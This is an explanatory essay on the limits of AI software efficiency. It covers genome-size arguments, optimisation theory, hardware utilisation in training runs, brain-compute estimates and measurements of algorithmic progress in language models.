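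His argument is roughly that a baby's brain grows from its genome in an ordinary womb and then learns from an ordinary childhood, so a program that did what the genome does could, with suitable experience, become as intelligent as a person. The program would need no more information than the genome, and probably a good deal less, since much of the genome deals with other parts of the body, such as the liver and bones. Even some of the brain's design is irrelevant to an AI, such as the instructions for which muscles to contract in order to vomit.

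Another argument, which doesn't depend on the size of the genome, also suggests that an intelligent program needn't be very large. People can learn to design rocket engines, although our ancestors never needed to. Evolution can't have prepared us for rockets in particular, so the brain must rely on general methods, such as looking for recurring patterns or noticing that things consist of smaller things. It is hard to see why such general methods would need an enormous program. This argument is plausible, but it doesn't provide an estimate of the program's size.

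#### The cell does much of the work

Myers objects that the genome isn't a program. He compares it to data, which the growing body uses as cells respond to one another and to their surroundings. His example is RHEB, a protein of only 184 amino acids, for which he estimates Kurzweil's method allows about 12 bytes. But to learn what RHEB does, biologists had to study how it affects several other proteins, and none of those effects is obvious from its sequence.

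This is a good reason to doubt that anyone could soon simulate a brain from its DNA. It doesn't refute the estimate of size, because a short description can still be hard to understand, just as a short computer program can behave in ways that take its author years to understand. The genome also specifies most of the cell's machinery, so that machinery isn't an independent source of instructions. The laws of physics help turn DNA into a body, but they were the same before brains existed, and species evolved different brains mainly through changes in their genomes.

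A genome needs a suitable cell to start in. Lizard DNA in a human egg would almost certainly not grow into a lizard. So the egg and the womb contribute some information that isn't included in the 775 megabytes. Nobody has measured how much, but the amount is probably small, because biologists know of no way other than DNA for a parent to pass on nearly as much detailed information.

#### The answer depends on the language

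The length of the shortest program for a task depends on the language it is written in, as explained in the first section. Tetris once fitted into a 6.5-kilobyte file. A programmer could shorten that file to nothing by building the game into a computer, which would then play Tetris whenever it opened an empty file.

Mathematicians have a partial answer to this. If *K*<sub>A</sub>(*x*) is the length of the shortest program for *x* in language A, and *K*<sub>B</sub>(*x*) is the length in language B, then

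*K*<sub>A</sub>(*x*) ≤ *K*<sub>B</sub>(*x*) + *c*

where *c* is the length of an interpreter, a program written in A that can run any program written in B. The value of *c* is the same whatever *x* is. To translate the genome into an ordinary programming language, we would need an interpreter for DNA, which would have to simulate the chemistry of a living cell. If that took 10 megabytes, it would barely change the estimate. If it took 10 terabytes, the size of the genome would tell us nothing useful.

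Some people who accept the genome argument guess that 10 megabytes would be enough for the interpreter, because the laws of physics are short and the genome already describes most of what is in a cell. That seems reasonable, but nobody has written the interpreter. The resulting program would also be extremely slow, because it would have to simulate the chemistry of billions of cells as they grow. The formula gives no limit on the length of a program that skips the chemistry and runs at a useful speed, and such a program might have to be much longer. This is the most serious weakness in the argument, because AI developers need a program they can run.

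#### Adults know more than the genome contains

Myers mocks the estimate by comparing it to counting the transistors in an Intel processor and concluding that operating systems, games and Microsoft Word contain very little information. The processor can run those programs, but somebody still has to write them.

He is right that an adult's knowledge isn't in the genome, as the figures above for the list of connections also show. But Kurzweil doesn't claim that it is. He thinks a person's connections organise themselves through experience. In an AI, the missing "software" would most obviously come from training data.

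Short programs already produce large AI models. A basic program for training a language model takes a few hundred lines, and 500 lines at 40 bytes each come to 20 kilobytes. A model with 100 billion parameters of 2 bytes each takes up 200 gigabytes, ten million times the size of the program that trained it. Almost all of the model's knowledge came from the training data. The 20 kilobytes exclude the libraries and compilers that the program relies on, which can take up several gigabytes, though most of their contents have nothing to do with training.

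The genome corresponds most closely to the training program together with whatever structure the model has before training, and an adult brain to the finished model. Comparing the size of the genome with the size of a trained model therefore compares instructions for learning with the result of learning.

#### A body has to grow

Myers says Kurzweil would have to simulate all of development to get from the genome to a brain. A brain forms as cells divide, move and send signals, and each step depends on the ones before it. The genome contains no picture of the finished organ that a programmer could copy. Letting the organism grow may be the quickest way to find out what its genome produces.

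Kurzweil can reply that engineers don't have to start from an embryo. They could study adult brains and write programs that do the same job, or invent a learning method that has little to do with biology. That may well be easier. But they would then no longer be translating the genome, so its size would not set an upper limit on the size of their program. It would only be a rough reason for optimism, since evolution produced intelligence from a short description and engineers might too.

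#### Microsoft Word is a poor measure

Kurzweil often says that the useful information in the human genome takes up less space than Microsoft Word. Others have made the same comparison with a recent version of Word, which takes up about 2.1 gigabytes, more than both copies of the genome together. The gut bacterium *E. coli* has a much smaller genome of about 1.25 megabytes, which would fit on a floppy disk, yet the bacterium can swim towards food, repair its outer wall and copy itself.

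Word is large mostly because nobody has a reason to make it small. Early versions came on about ten floppy disks and were already useful for writing letters. A fair comparison would use the shortest program that does everything Word does, and nobody knows how long that is. The genome also contains useless material, so it isn't as short as it could be either. Kurzweil's estimate for the brain doesn't depend on the comparison with Word.

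### Short programs can be slow and hard to find

The length of a program is a poor guide to its running time, and some Turing machines are extreme examples. A Turing machine is a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a fixed table of rules. With five states and two symbols, the table fits into 46 bits, less than 6 bytes. One machine of this size runs for 47,176,870 steps before it stops. The longest-running known machine with six states takes a number of steps that has far too many digits to write out.

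The genome's small size also does not limit how much calculation or experience a short program for intelligence would need, because the brain calculates and learns after the genome has been copied.

A short program would also be hard to find. Kurzweil's 25 million bytes are 200 million bits, so the number of possible programs of that length has about 60 million digits. Massalin's superoptimiser could exhaustively search only programs of about a dozen instructions. Knowing that a good program fits into 25 megabytes hardly narrows the search, although researchers don't search blindly and many different programs might work.

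Some existing training programs are already thousands of times shorter than the functional part of the genome, and they produce systems that can write software and prove theorems. We therefore no longer need biology to show that a short program can lead to impressive abilities. Because these programs are already so short, code size can't be what separates today's AI from human-level AI. If something is missing, making the program shorter probably won't supply it.

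A superhuman programmer would have to find a better learning method among an immense number of short programs that look plausible. Evolution did this through trial and error in vast numbers of animals over hundreds of millions of years, which is far more trials than an AI company can run.

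## Where gains in efficiency run out

Even an unlimited search for faster programs would eventually run out of improvements. For a few problems, mathematicians have proved roughly how fast the best possible program can be, and a chip's top speed limits every program that runs on it. Nobody has found a comparable limit for the efficiency of AI software, so people estimate one from the human brain.

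### No perfect optimiser

A perfect optimiser would take any program and return the fastest program that does the same thing. It can't exist, because it would solve the halting problem, the problem of determining whether any given program eventually stops or runs forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this in every case. Suppose a program H could. Someone could then write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to check whether that program stops when given its own text as input. D runs forever if H's answer is yes and stops if it is no. When D is given its own text, it does the opposite of H's answer, so H is wrong about D.

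Turing's proof that no general method can determine whether a program stops also rules out a perfect optimiser, one that always finds the fastest equivalent program. For any program P, one can write a new program that runs P, ignores the result and then prints 0. If P stops, the fastest equivalent of the new program prints 0 at once. If P never stops, the new program and all its equivalents print nothing. Running the optimised version and checking whether a 0 appears immediately would therefore settle whether P stops, which Turing proved impossible in general. Nearly the same argument rules out an optimiser that always finds the shortest equivalent program.

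The proof leaves a lot of room for improvement in practice, because it only rules out a method that works for every program. For short code without loops, a theorem prover can often prove that two versions are equivalent, as one did for STOKE. The proof also doesn't measure how much time ordinary programs waste, so an optimiser could make almost every real program a hundred times faster without contradicting it.

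Some problems have no fastest program. In 1967 Manuel Blum showed how to construct problems where, for any program that solves the problem, another is far faster on almost all inputs. But these problems are artificial and have little to do with the software people use.

Leonid Levin's universal search, from 1973, shows how expensive complete generality is. It works on any problem whose answers are easy to check. The search runs all possible programs side by side, checks whatever they produce, and stops when an answer passes. A program *n* bits long gets about 1/2<sup>*n*</sup> of the running time. If that program would find the answer in time *t*, the search takes at most about

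2<sup>*n*</sup> × *t*

plus the time for checking. The factor 2<sup>*n*</sup> stays the same however large the problem gets, so in theory no other method is more than a constant factor faster. The constant is the trouble. If the best program takes a microsecond and is 5 bytes long, the search may need 13 days. If it is 10 bytes long, the search may need 38 billion years. AlphaEvolve avoids this cost by starting from human-written code and a language model's guesses, but it has no guarantee of finding the best program.

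### Limits that mathematicians can prove

Sorting has one of the tightest known limits. A million items can be in 1,000,000! different orders (1 × 2 × 3 and so on up to a million). A comparison between two items has two possible outcomes, so *k* comparisons can distinguish at most 2<sup>*k*</sup> orders. In the worst case, a method that works only by comparing items therefore needs at least

log<sub>2</sub>(1,000,000!) ≈ 18.49 million comparisons

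Merge sort, which John von Neumann devised in 1945, never needs more than 18.95 million comparisons to sort a million items. No programmer, however clever, could write a method that sorts by comparing items and lowers that maximum by more than 2.5 per cent.

The limit applies only to comparisons, though. To sort 32-bit whole numbers, a program can put them into 256 piles according to their last eight bits, stack the piles in order, and repeat this for the other three groups of eight bits. This sorts the numbers without comparing any two of them. Two programs that make the same comparisons can also run at very different speeds, which is how AlphaDev could still improve routines for sorting a few items.

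Nobody knows the minimum number of operations needed to multiply two matrices. Each operation combines two numbers, and any method has to use all 34 million entries of two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices, so it needs at least about 17 million operations. The standard method needs 137 billion, about 8,000 times as many, and the best possible method could be anywhere in between. The work in the standard method increases with the cube of the matrices' width. Strassen's method reduces the exponent from 3 to about 2.81, and the best known result in theory is about 2.37. The exponent can't go below 2, but nobody has ruled out 2 itself. The methods with the lowest exponents are impractical, however.

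Gaps like this are common. Nobody has even ruled out a method that is fast on every case of the satisfiability problem, on which Fichte and colleagues tested twenty years of solvers. So for most problems, mathematicians have not proved whether large gains are possible.

### Peak speed and memory traffic

Most programs run below a chip's peak speed because they have to wait for data. The roofline model, a standard way to estimate how much this matters, uses the number of operations a program does for each byte it moves to or from memory:

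highest possible speed = the smaller of (peak speed) and (memory speed × operations per byte)

A graph of a chip's speed against the number of operations a program does per byte rises and then goes flat, like a roof. Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, quotes round figures from Jacob Cannell, an engineer who writes about brains and AI hardware. A top AI chip of about 2022 could do 10<sup>15</sup> simple operations a second but fetch only 10<sup>12</sup> bytes. To reach peak speed, a program must therefore do about 1,000 operations for every byte. The table applies this to several jobs that use two-byte numbers. A token is a word or part of a word.

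| Job | Operations per byte | Highest share of peak speed |
|---|---|---|
| Adding two long lists of numbers | 0.17 | 0.02% |
| Running a language model for one user, one token at a time | 1 | 0.1% |
| Running it for 100 users at once | 100 | 10% |
| Multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices | 1,365 | 100% |

The matrix figure assumes that each entry crosses between the memory and the chip only once, which is what Schardl's blocks were meant to approach. For the jobs higher up, faster arithmetic would not help, so the programmer has to reduce the data traffic. A data shortage can be hard to notice because the chip can still register as busy, as *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) points out.

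### What is left in a training run

For a training run, engineers calculate utilisation from the number of tokens processed:

utilisation = (tokens per second × FLOP per token) ÷ peak FLOP per second

Training takes about six operations per token for each parameter in use, two to calculate the model's output and four to work out how to adjust the parameter. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends aiming to use more than 40 per cent of the hardware's peak speed for these operations. At 40 per cent, faster code could speed up training by at most the factor of 2.5 given in the first section.

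Real training runs vary a lot in efficiency. The training in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering dangerous material out of training data, was unusually efficient on a small cluster. Training the language model in *EngGPT2* (2026) was much less efficient, and so was the largest run here, which the AI company Reflection describes in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

| Training run | Chips | Utilisation | Most that faster code could gain |
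|---|---|---|---|
| *Deep Ignorance* | 128 | 56% | 1.8× |
| *EngGPT2*, main training | Up to 512 | 21% | 4.8× |
| *EngGPT2*, later stage | 64 | 8% | 12.5× |
| Beam, main training at its steady rate | 6,144 | 21% | 4.8× |
| Beam, later stage with long texts | Not given | 13.7% | 7.3× |
| Beam, later stage with very long texts | Not given | 7.7% | 13× |

The last column overstates the possible gains, because chips often can't reach their advertised peak speed. *LLMQ* (2025) found that one big matrix multiplication, nearly the ideal job for a chip, reached only three quarters of the advertised speed on one type of Nvidia chip. On the chips used in *Deep Ignorance*, the highest speed to expect from such a job was 80 per cent of the official peak. The *Deep Ignorance* run had therefore already reached 70 per cent of the achievable speed and could become at most 1.4 times faster. With the same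 practical limit, a run at 40 per cent of the official peak could become twice as fast.

Large runs lose speed partly because thousands of chips have to exchange results and wait for one another. Beam's engineers made each training step 10 per cent faster by replacing one small routine that was taking up so much of each chip that it held up this communication. Breakdowns also slow training. The run restarted 103 times in 22 days and typically lost about an hour each time, including the time to get back up to speed. After a set of fixes, the share of time spent on useful training rose from 73 to 92 per cent. Over the whole run, leaving aside 1.7 days when the cluster did other work, useful training used only about 15 per cent of the chips' peak capacity. Coding agents might well help with these ordinary engineering problems.

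Some of Beam's low utilisation probably comes from a deliberate choice to use only 23 billion of its 501 billion parameters for any one token. This saves a lot of calculation, but the chips have to send tokens to wherever the right parameters are. A denser model could have higher utilisation and still take longer to reach the same ability, so an engineer who tried only to raise utilisation might slow training down.

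Better code can still train models of this kind faster. According to *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), a free software package trained another sparse model at 1,233 trillion operations a second per chip on 256 chips of the same generation. That is about 2.6 times Beam's steady rate, which works out at about 470 trillion. The ratio doesn't measure how much speed Beam's engineers left unused, because the models differ, training on the smaller cluster was easier, and lower-precision arithmetic may explain part of the difference.

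### Changing the arithmetic

The ceiling applies to a fixed calculation at a fixed precision. A chip can do more operations per second on numbers with fewer digits, and shorter numbers also take less time to move. Most large training runs have used 16-bit numbers. In *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining*, Hu (2026) trained a model of 8 billion parameters mostly with 4-bit numbers, which can take only 16 different values. To make so few values useful, the program gives each small block of numbers a shared scale factor. In some calculations it also rounds up or down at random, so that the errors tend to cancel out. For example, 2.3 lies between the available values 2 and 3, so it becomes 3 with a probability of 30 per cent and 2 otherwise.

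| Version | Tokens per second per chip | Final training error compared with 16-bit |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 18,800 | – |
| 4-bit with Nvidia's software, last four blocks of the model in 16-bit | 27,100 | 0.87% higher |
| 4-bit with Hu's own code | 37,200 | 2.11% higher |

The 16-bit version ran at about 44 per cent utilisation, so perfect 16-bit code could have been at most 2.3 times as fast. Hu's code nearly doubled the speed, and in principle 4-bit code could exceed the 16-bit limit. Most of the work was in the code around the multiplications, because calculating the scales and packing the numbers can cancel out the gain. Agents are getting good at this sort of skilled kernel programming, but the gains from using smaller numbers can't continue for long, because a number needs at least one bit. That leaves only two halvings after 4-bit numbers, and the loss of accuracy is already noticeable.

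The other way past the ceiling is to do fewer operations. Beam does this by leaving most of its 501 billion parameters idle for each token. Using all of them would take about 21 times as much calculation, although the model would probably also be more capable. Gains of this kind improve AI software efficiency, and a chip's specification doesn't limit them.

### The brain as a yardstick

The amount of computation the brain does is enough for human intelligence. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) estimated this amount by starting with the retina, the layer at the back of the eye that detects edges and movement. The retina makes about a million such detections ten times a second, and a robot vision program needed about 100 instructions for each one, so matching the retina would take about a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times larger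 than the retina, so Moravec estimated that matching the whole brain would take 10<sup>14</sup> instructions a second, assuming very efficient programs. This estimate could be wrong because the rest of the brain may not work like the retina.

For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods of estimating the answer. The one he trusted most counts signals crossing synapses, the connections between neurons. Perhaps 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> signals cross synapses each second, and if a computer needs between 1 and 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of each, the total is between 10<sup>13</sup> and 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP per second. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second would be enough, and gave less than a 10 per cent chance that the task requires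 more than 10<sup>21</sup>. He stressed that these figures don't show the minimum, since the most efficient program might not resemble a brain.

Byrnes argues for a lower figure, and calls 10<sup>14</sup> a very conservative upper limit. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly, or it can simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator that multiplies them, which takes vastly more computation. He thinks counting every signal in the brain is closer to simulating the calculator. A program that used the brain's methods directly might need a hundredth as much computation, though he doesn't try to justify that number. He was 75 per cent confident that a single high-end gaming computer from 2023 could run a human-level AI, once people had spent a few years improving the software. His main doubt is that researchers may miss some principle that saves the brain a lot of computation, and use much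 more computation to make up for it.

Jacob Cannell, in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, objects that chips are badly suited to computation like the brain's. A synapse stores information and calculates with it in the same place, and most synapses are inactive at any moment. A chip has to fetch information from memory first, and it is fast only when it performs the same operation on large blocks of numbers. He estimates that the brain performs 10<sup>14</sup> synaptic operations a second, which he thinks might be equivalent to 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP per second on a chip. The roofline model gives a similar answer. If each synaptic operation needs its own trip to memory, a chip that can make 10<sup>12</sup> trips a second reaches only a thousandth of its peak speed, and matching one brain would take 100 chips.

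Byrnes replies that the brain uses only a little of its knowledge at any moment. He first estimated that an adult's knowledge would fit into 10 gigabytes, which a gaming graphics card could read 100 times a second. He later raised this to 100 gigabytes, partly because of a man who is said to have memorised at least 9,000 books. The new figure exceeds the card's memory, which makes Cannell's objection harder to dismiss, but Byrnes has kept his conclusion.

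### How far AI training is from its limit

Learning takes computation too. Thirty years is about 10<sup>9</sup> seconds, so a brain running at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second does about 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP while a person grows up and becomes an expert. Cannell's equivalent figure for chips is 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Beam's main training took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, going by its size and the 23.8 trillion tokens it processed, which is already comparable to a human lifetime. The difference in data is much larger. If a person takes in one piece of data a second, Beam processed about 24,000 times as many, though a second of seeing and hearing clearly contains more information than one token of text.

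Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, use the brain to estimate how much better AI software could get. They start from a future AI that can do all the work of AI research, and assume that training it will take 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP. That is 10,000 times the figure for a human lifetime, which they widen to a range of 100 to a million. They then estimate how far human learning itself is from the limit:

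| What could be better than in human learning | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Much more data for a network the size of the brain | 10 to 100,000× |
| A larger share of relevant data | 3 to 10× |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300× |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints, such as slow signals | 3 to 100× |
| Combining the best of human genetic variation | 3 to 10× |
| Better learning algorithms | 3 to 30× |
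| Direct exchange of information between copies | 3 to 10× |

Multiplying these together gives a gain of between about 10<sup>4</sup> and 10<sup>14</sup>. Davidson and Houlden cut the top to 10<sup>10</sup> because some of the items may overlap. Including the gap between AI and human learning brings the total to between 10<sup>6</sup> and 10<sup>16</sup>. They say the calculation involves a fair amount of guesswork, and the top of the final range is ten billion times the bottom.

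The largest item depends on the rule that language models learn most efficiently when they train on about 20 tokens per parameter. By this rule, a brain with 10<sup>14</sup> synapses would need millions of years of experience to make good use of them, far more than a human lifetime. But Byrnes doubts that the rule applies to brains, because he thinks they learn in a very different way. Without this item, the top of the uncut range falls from 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>9</sup>.

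Davidson and Houlden's estimate means that, with the same compute, better software could produce an AI as capable as one that would have needed up to 10<sup>16</sup> times more compute with the old software. It doesn't mean that developers could train the same AI with 10<sup>16</sup> times less compute. That would take 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP, which a gaming card does in about a hundredth of a second. They think the limit on such reductions could be much lower. AI software efficiency is usually measured by how much less compute is needed to reach the same ability, so past measurements are a poor guide to the larger range of gains that may be possible with fixed compute.

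Cannell doubts that software could suddenly improve by many factors of ten. Evolution tried an enormous number of designs and repeatedly arrived at similar ones, and AI researchers have now arrived at neural networks too. He compares this with old game consoles, whose programmers soon found nearly everything the hardware could do. One commenter asked why software couldn't extend whatever set Einstein's brain apart from an average one, since his brain didn't use more computation. Cannell answered that fame exaggerates differences in ability, and that the most able people seem to be near a plateau. Another commenter expected software alone to yield a gain of 10 to 1,000 times before further progress required new hardware.

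Past progress fits the lower estimates better, but it can't rule out the higher ones. The largest gain in training efficiency that Davidson and Houlden cite is about 100-fold over three years, for models at the level of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Even the bottom of their range is 10,000 times larger than that gain.

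## How more efficient code turns into more capable AI

A team that makes one routine in its training program much faster may barely shorten the training run, because the other routines take as long as before. The computer architect Gene Amdahl described this problem in 1967. If a routine takes a share *p* of the running time and someone makes it *s* times faster, the whole program becomes faster by a factor of

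1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Under Amdahl's law, speeding up one part of a program is limited in its effect by the time the rest takes. For example, a routine that takes 30 per cent of a program's running time might be made 52 times faster, the same speedup that Anthropic's models reached on a small training program. The routine would then take 0.6 per cent of the old running time, but the other 70 per cent would remain. The program would take 70.6 per cent of its old time, making it 1.42 times faster. Even if the routine took no time, the program would be only 1.43 times faster.

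| Routine's share of running time | Whole program if the routine is 1.23× faster | 10× faster | 52× faster | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.01× | 1.05× | 1.05× | 1.05× |
| 30% | 1.06× | 1.37× | 1.42× | 1.43× |
| 90% | 1.20× | 5.3× | 8.5× | 10× |

AlphaEvolve's matrix multiplication kernel, which took up about a twentieth of Gemini's training time, belongs in the top row. Making it 23 per cent faster shortened the training by 1 per cent. If a superhuman programmer had then made the kernel infinitely fast, training time would have fallen by only about another 4 per cent.

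To speed up a whole training run, programmers have to improve nearly every part of it, including data loading and communication between chips. Cheap coding agents may help most with this work, since they can improve hundreds of small routines that no specialist had time for.

### Larger runs, more experiments and more copies

If a team makes its whole training program twice as fast, it can do twice as much calculation in the same time and train a larger model. Developers usually increase the number of parameters and the amount of training text by the same factor, so doubling the compute allows about 1.4 times as much of each.

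Larger training runs have produced new abilities in the past. Eth and Davidson describe GPT-3 as basically a scaled-up GPT-2, yet GPT-3 could write working code and translate between languages, while GPT-2 mostly produced incoherent text. But OpenAI used far more than twice as much compute for GPT-3 as for GPT-2, and a single doubling has a modest effect.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks to put 179 models on one scale of ability. GPT-4 scores 1.60 on it and GPT-5 scores 2.65. By comparing models of different sizes built with the same method and data, they estimated that ability rises by about 0.168 times the natural logarithm of the increase in compute. Doubling the compute therefore adds

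0.168 × ln 2 ≈ 0.12

which is about a ninth of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 models and also found a modest effect. By their estimate, a model that scores 50 per cent on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, would score about 56 per cent with twice the training compute.

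The team could also use the saved time to run twice as many trials of new ideas on small models, or to run bigger trials. A programmer who only writes fast code can therefore help to improve training methods. Small trials can still mislead. Alex Paino, who helped to train GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good on small models and then disappoint on large ones, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

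With faster code for running a finished model, a company can run more copies on the same chips or let each copy calculate for longer before it answers. Longer calculation can make a model considerably more capable. Epoch AI estimates that on some science and mathematics tests, the gain from early reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, was about the same as the gain from ten times more training compute.

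Running more copies of a model gets more work done but doesn't make any copy more capable. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds it implausible that any number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If that is right, extra copies of a weak model help only with the parts of research that the model can already do.

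### One gain compared with yearly growth

The compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. At that rate it doubles in

ln 2 / ln 5 ≈ 0.43 years

or about five months. So if a programmer doubles the speed of a company's training code once, the company can do today what it would otherwise have done five months later. Three years on, its largest run will be 250 times today's instead of 125 times, and it will still be five months ahead. Growth will still be fivefold a year.

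To raise the growth rate from 5 to 10 times a year, programmers would have to double the speed of the code every year. They would soon reach a limit, because code running at 40 per cent utilisation can be sped up by a factor of 2.5 at most. That one-time gain would equal only about seven months of growth. AlphaEvolve's 1 per cent reduction in training time equalled about two days.

Even these figures overstate the gain, because training methods improve as well. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that the gains from better hardware, higher spending and better algorithms multiply to the equivalent of about ten times more compute each year. At that rate, one doubling is worth three and a half months of progress. On Ho and colleagues' scale, the best models improved by 0.55 a year, so the 0.12 from a doubling is worth about two and a half months.

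### What a fast programmer can't supply

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 post by Byrnes, separates optimisation (fitting a calculation to particular chips) from improvements in learning algorithms and data. Byrnes thinks optimisation could make a hasty first version perhaps 20 times faster. Many months later, after programmers have made the easy improvements, it might still be possible to make the code three times faster. FlashAttention, a way of calculating attention that moves less data, tripled the speed of some training set-ups by itself. But Byrnes doesn't believe such gains can keep multiplying every year, because they run into the same limit on utilisation.

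He tests his account on nanochat, a small language model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 for about $43,000, and nanochat costs about $73 to train, some 600 times less. Byrnes suggests how the saving might break down:

| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6× |
| Better learning algorithms | 5× |
| Optimisation | 2.5× |
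| Better training data | 8× |
| All four multiplied | 600× |

These factors are guesses, and Byrnes says he has never trained a language model. If they are about right, fast code contributed the least. GPT-2 was trained on web pages linked to on Reddit, while nanochat is trained on educational text selected far more carefully.

Some optimisation doesn't show up as progress. Suppose a company buys more chips, and the extra traffic between them cuts utilisation from 60 per cent to 40. Its engineers then restore it to 60. The code is now 1.5 times faster on the new machines, but an outsider sees only that the company has more chips and the same utilisation as before. Byrnes suspects that some AI companies count such work as an efficiency gain and then count the extra chips as well. He thinks this helps explain why Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving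 about fourfold a year.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han tested how much of the progress came from data. They took one publicly known training recipe and one public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on different pairings of the two. At their largest budget of 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, the newest text cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and the newest recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7. Together they improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 44-fold, so combining improvements that were measured separately can overstate their total effect.

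Patel and Han don't conclude that work on models and code was unimportant. Large training runs tend to break, for example because the adjustments to the parameters grow out of control or the chips run out of memory. Much of the research on models has gone into preventing these failures, and kernels such as FlashAttention helped. Without that work, a team couldn't have used a hundred thousand chips for one run, even if it owned them. Experiments on small models don't show this benefit, because small runs rarely have these problems.

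Some improvements, like those behind ChatGPT, add abilities without saving compute. To make them, somebody has to decide what the model should learn and find a way to teach it.

### Measuring AI software efficiency

Researchers measure AI software efficiency by choosing a test score and comparing how much training compute models from different years needed to reach it. If one model needed 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in 2023 and another needed 10<sup>23</sup> for the same score in 2024, efficiency rose tenfold in a year. An early study, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, fell 44-fold by 2019, halving about every 16 months.

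Language models are harder to compare. Companies often keep their training compute secret, and a test can go from too hard to too easy within two years. Researchers have dealt with these problems in two main ways.

One method is to draw lines on a graph. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) does this for a series of scores on an index of ten tests. For each score, it picks out the models that reached that score with less compute than any earlier model. The slope of a line through those models shows how fast the compute needed to reach the score was falling.

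The alternative is to fit a statistical model. Ho and colleagues started from their estimate of how much ability a given increase in compute buys. They then looked at how much the best models had improved beyond what their extra compute explained. The answer was 0.297 points a year. To get the same improvement from compute alone, a developer would have needed

e<sup>0.297/0.168</sup> ≈ 6

times as much each year, so they estimate that efficiency rose about sixfold a year. An earlier study that Ho also led, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), had used a different statistical model and arrived at about threefold.

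Mertens and colleagues used statistics to separate the progress that all developers shared from each company's own advantage. The shared progress amounted to a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024, or roughly 3.5 times a year.

| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Models from 2012 to 2023, first stage of training only | 3× | 1.5–64× |
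| Ho and colleagues | The most capable models, up to 2025 | 6× | 1–50× |
| MIRI | Cheapest models to reach each score, 2023 to 2025 | 16× (median) or 57× (weighted average) | 2–200×, around an overall guess of 20× |
| Mertens and colleagues | Progress shared by all developers, 2022 to 2025 | About 3.5× | – |
| Patel and Han | Small models, public recipes and text, 2019 to 2025 | 1.57× | 1.49–1.65× |
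| Epoch AI | A best guess from all the evidence, including later stages of training | 10× | 2–50× |

The estimates disagree partly because they measure different things. MIRI measured catch-up, which is how quickly developers can match what an earlier model has already done. Catching up is easier than getting there first, because developers can train a small model on a large one's answers, a method called distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the larger model's abilities and needed 3 per cent of the compute. That 3 per cent excludes the compute used to train the larger model, which had to exist first. The MIRI estimate is therefore better evidence about how fast abilities spread to smaller developers than about how fast the best models improve.

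The data are also very noisy. The full version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* reports a yearly gain of 2.1-fold at one score and about 30,000-fold at another. A critic in the comments objected that a reliable method wouldn't produce such different results, and suspected that a few models with wastefully large training runs were behind the high estimate. When the analyst removed the two most suspect models, the average yearly gain fell from 57-fold to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. Other problems are harder to fix. Developers may tune newer models to do well on the tests, and reasoning models move some of the computation from training to use.

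Ho and colleagues' sixfold figure depends heavily on how they estimated the effect of compute. They had only three families of models, all from Meta, with four models in each. Using only the LLaMA 2 family gives a gain of 4 times a year, while using only LLaMA 3.1 gives 20 times. They couldn't explain the difference.

Such estimates also tend to assume that every company's software is equally good at any given time. The researcher Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could have made the threefold estimate up to nine times too high. The assumption is clearly false, since Mertens and colleagues found that even a single company can produce two models that differ more than 40-fold in efficiency.

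Epoch AI's tenfold figure comes from a post whose writer admits that his number might change from day to day. Tadepalli finds that the estimates differ by a factor of about ten, a wider range than for any other input to his calculations about AI research. In nearly all of them, efficiency improves by several times a year. The exception is Patel and Han's experiment, whose largest runs used a millionth of the compute in the 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP example from the first section.

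A gain in efficiency can also matter much more for small models than for the best ones. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 per cent of the best models' performance to compute. In their data, the best model of early 2025 used about 5,000 times as much training compute as the best model of 2023, an increase far larger than the 7.5-fold gain from shared methods. Among the main developers, though, the smallest model able to reach a fixed low score needed 50 times less compute by the end of the period.

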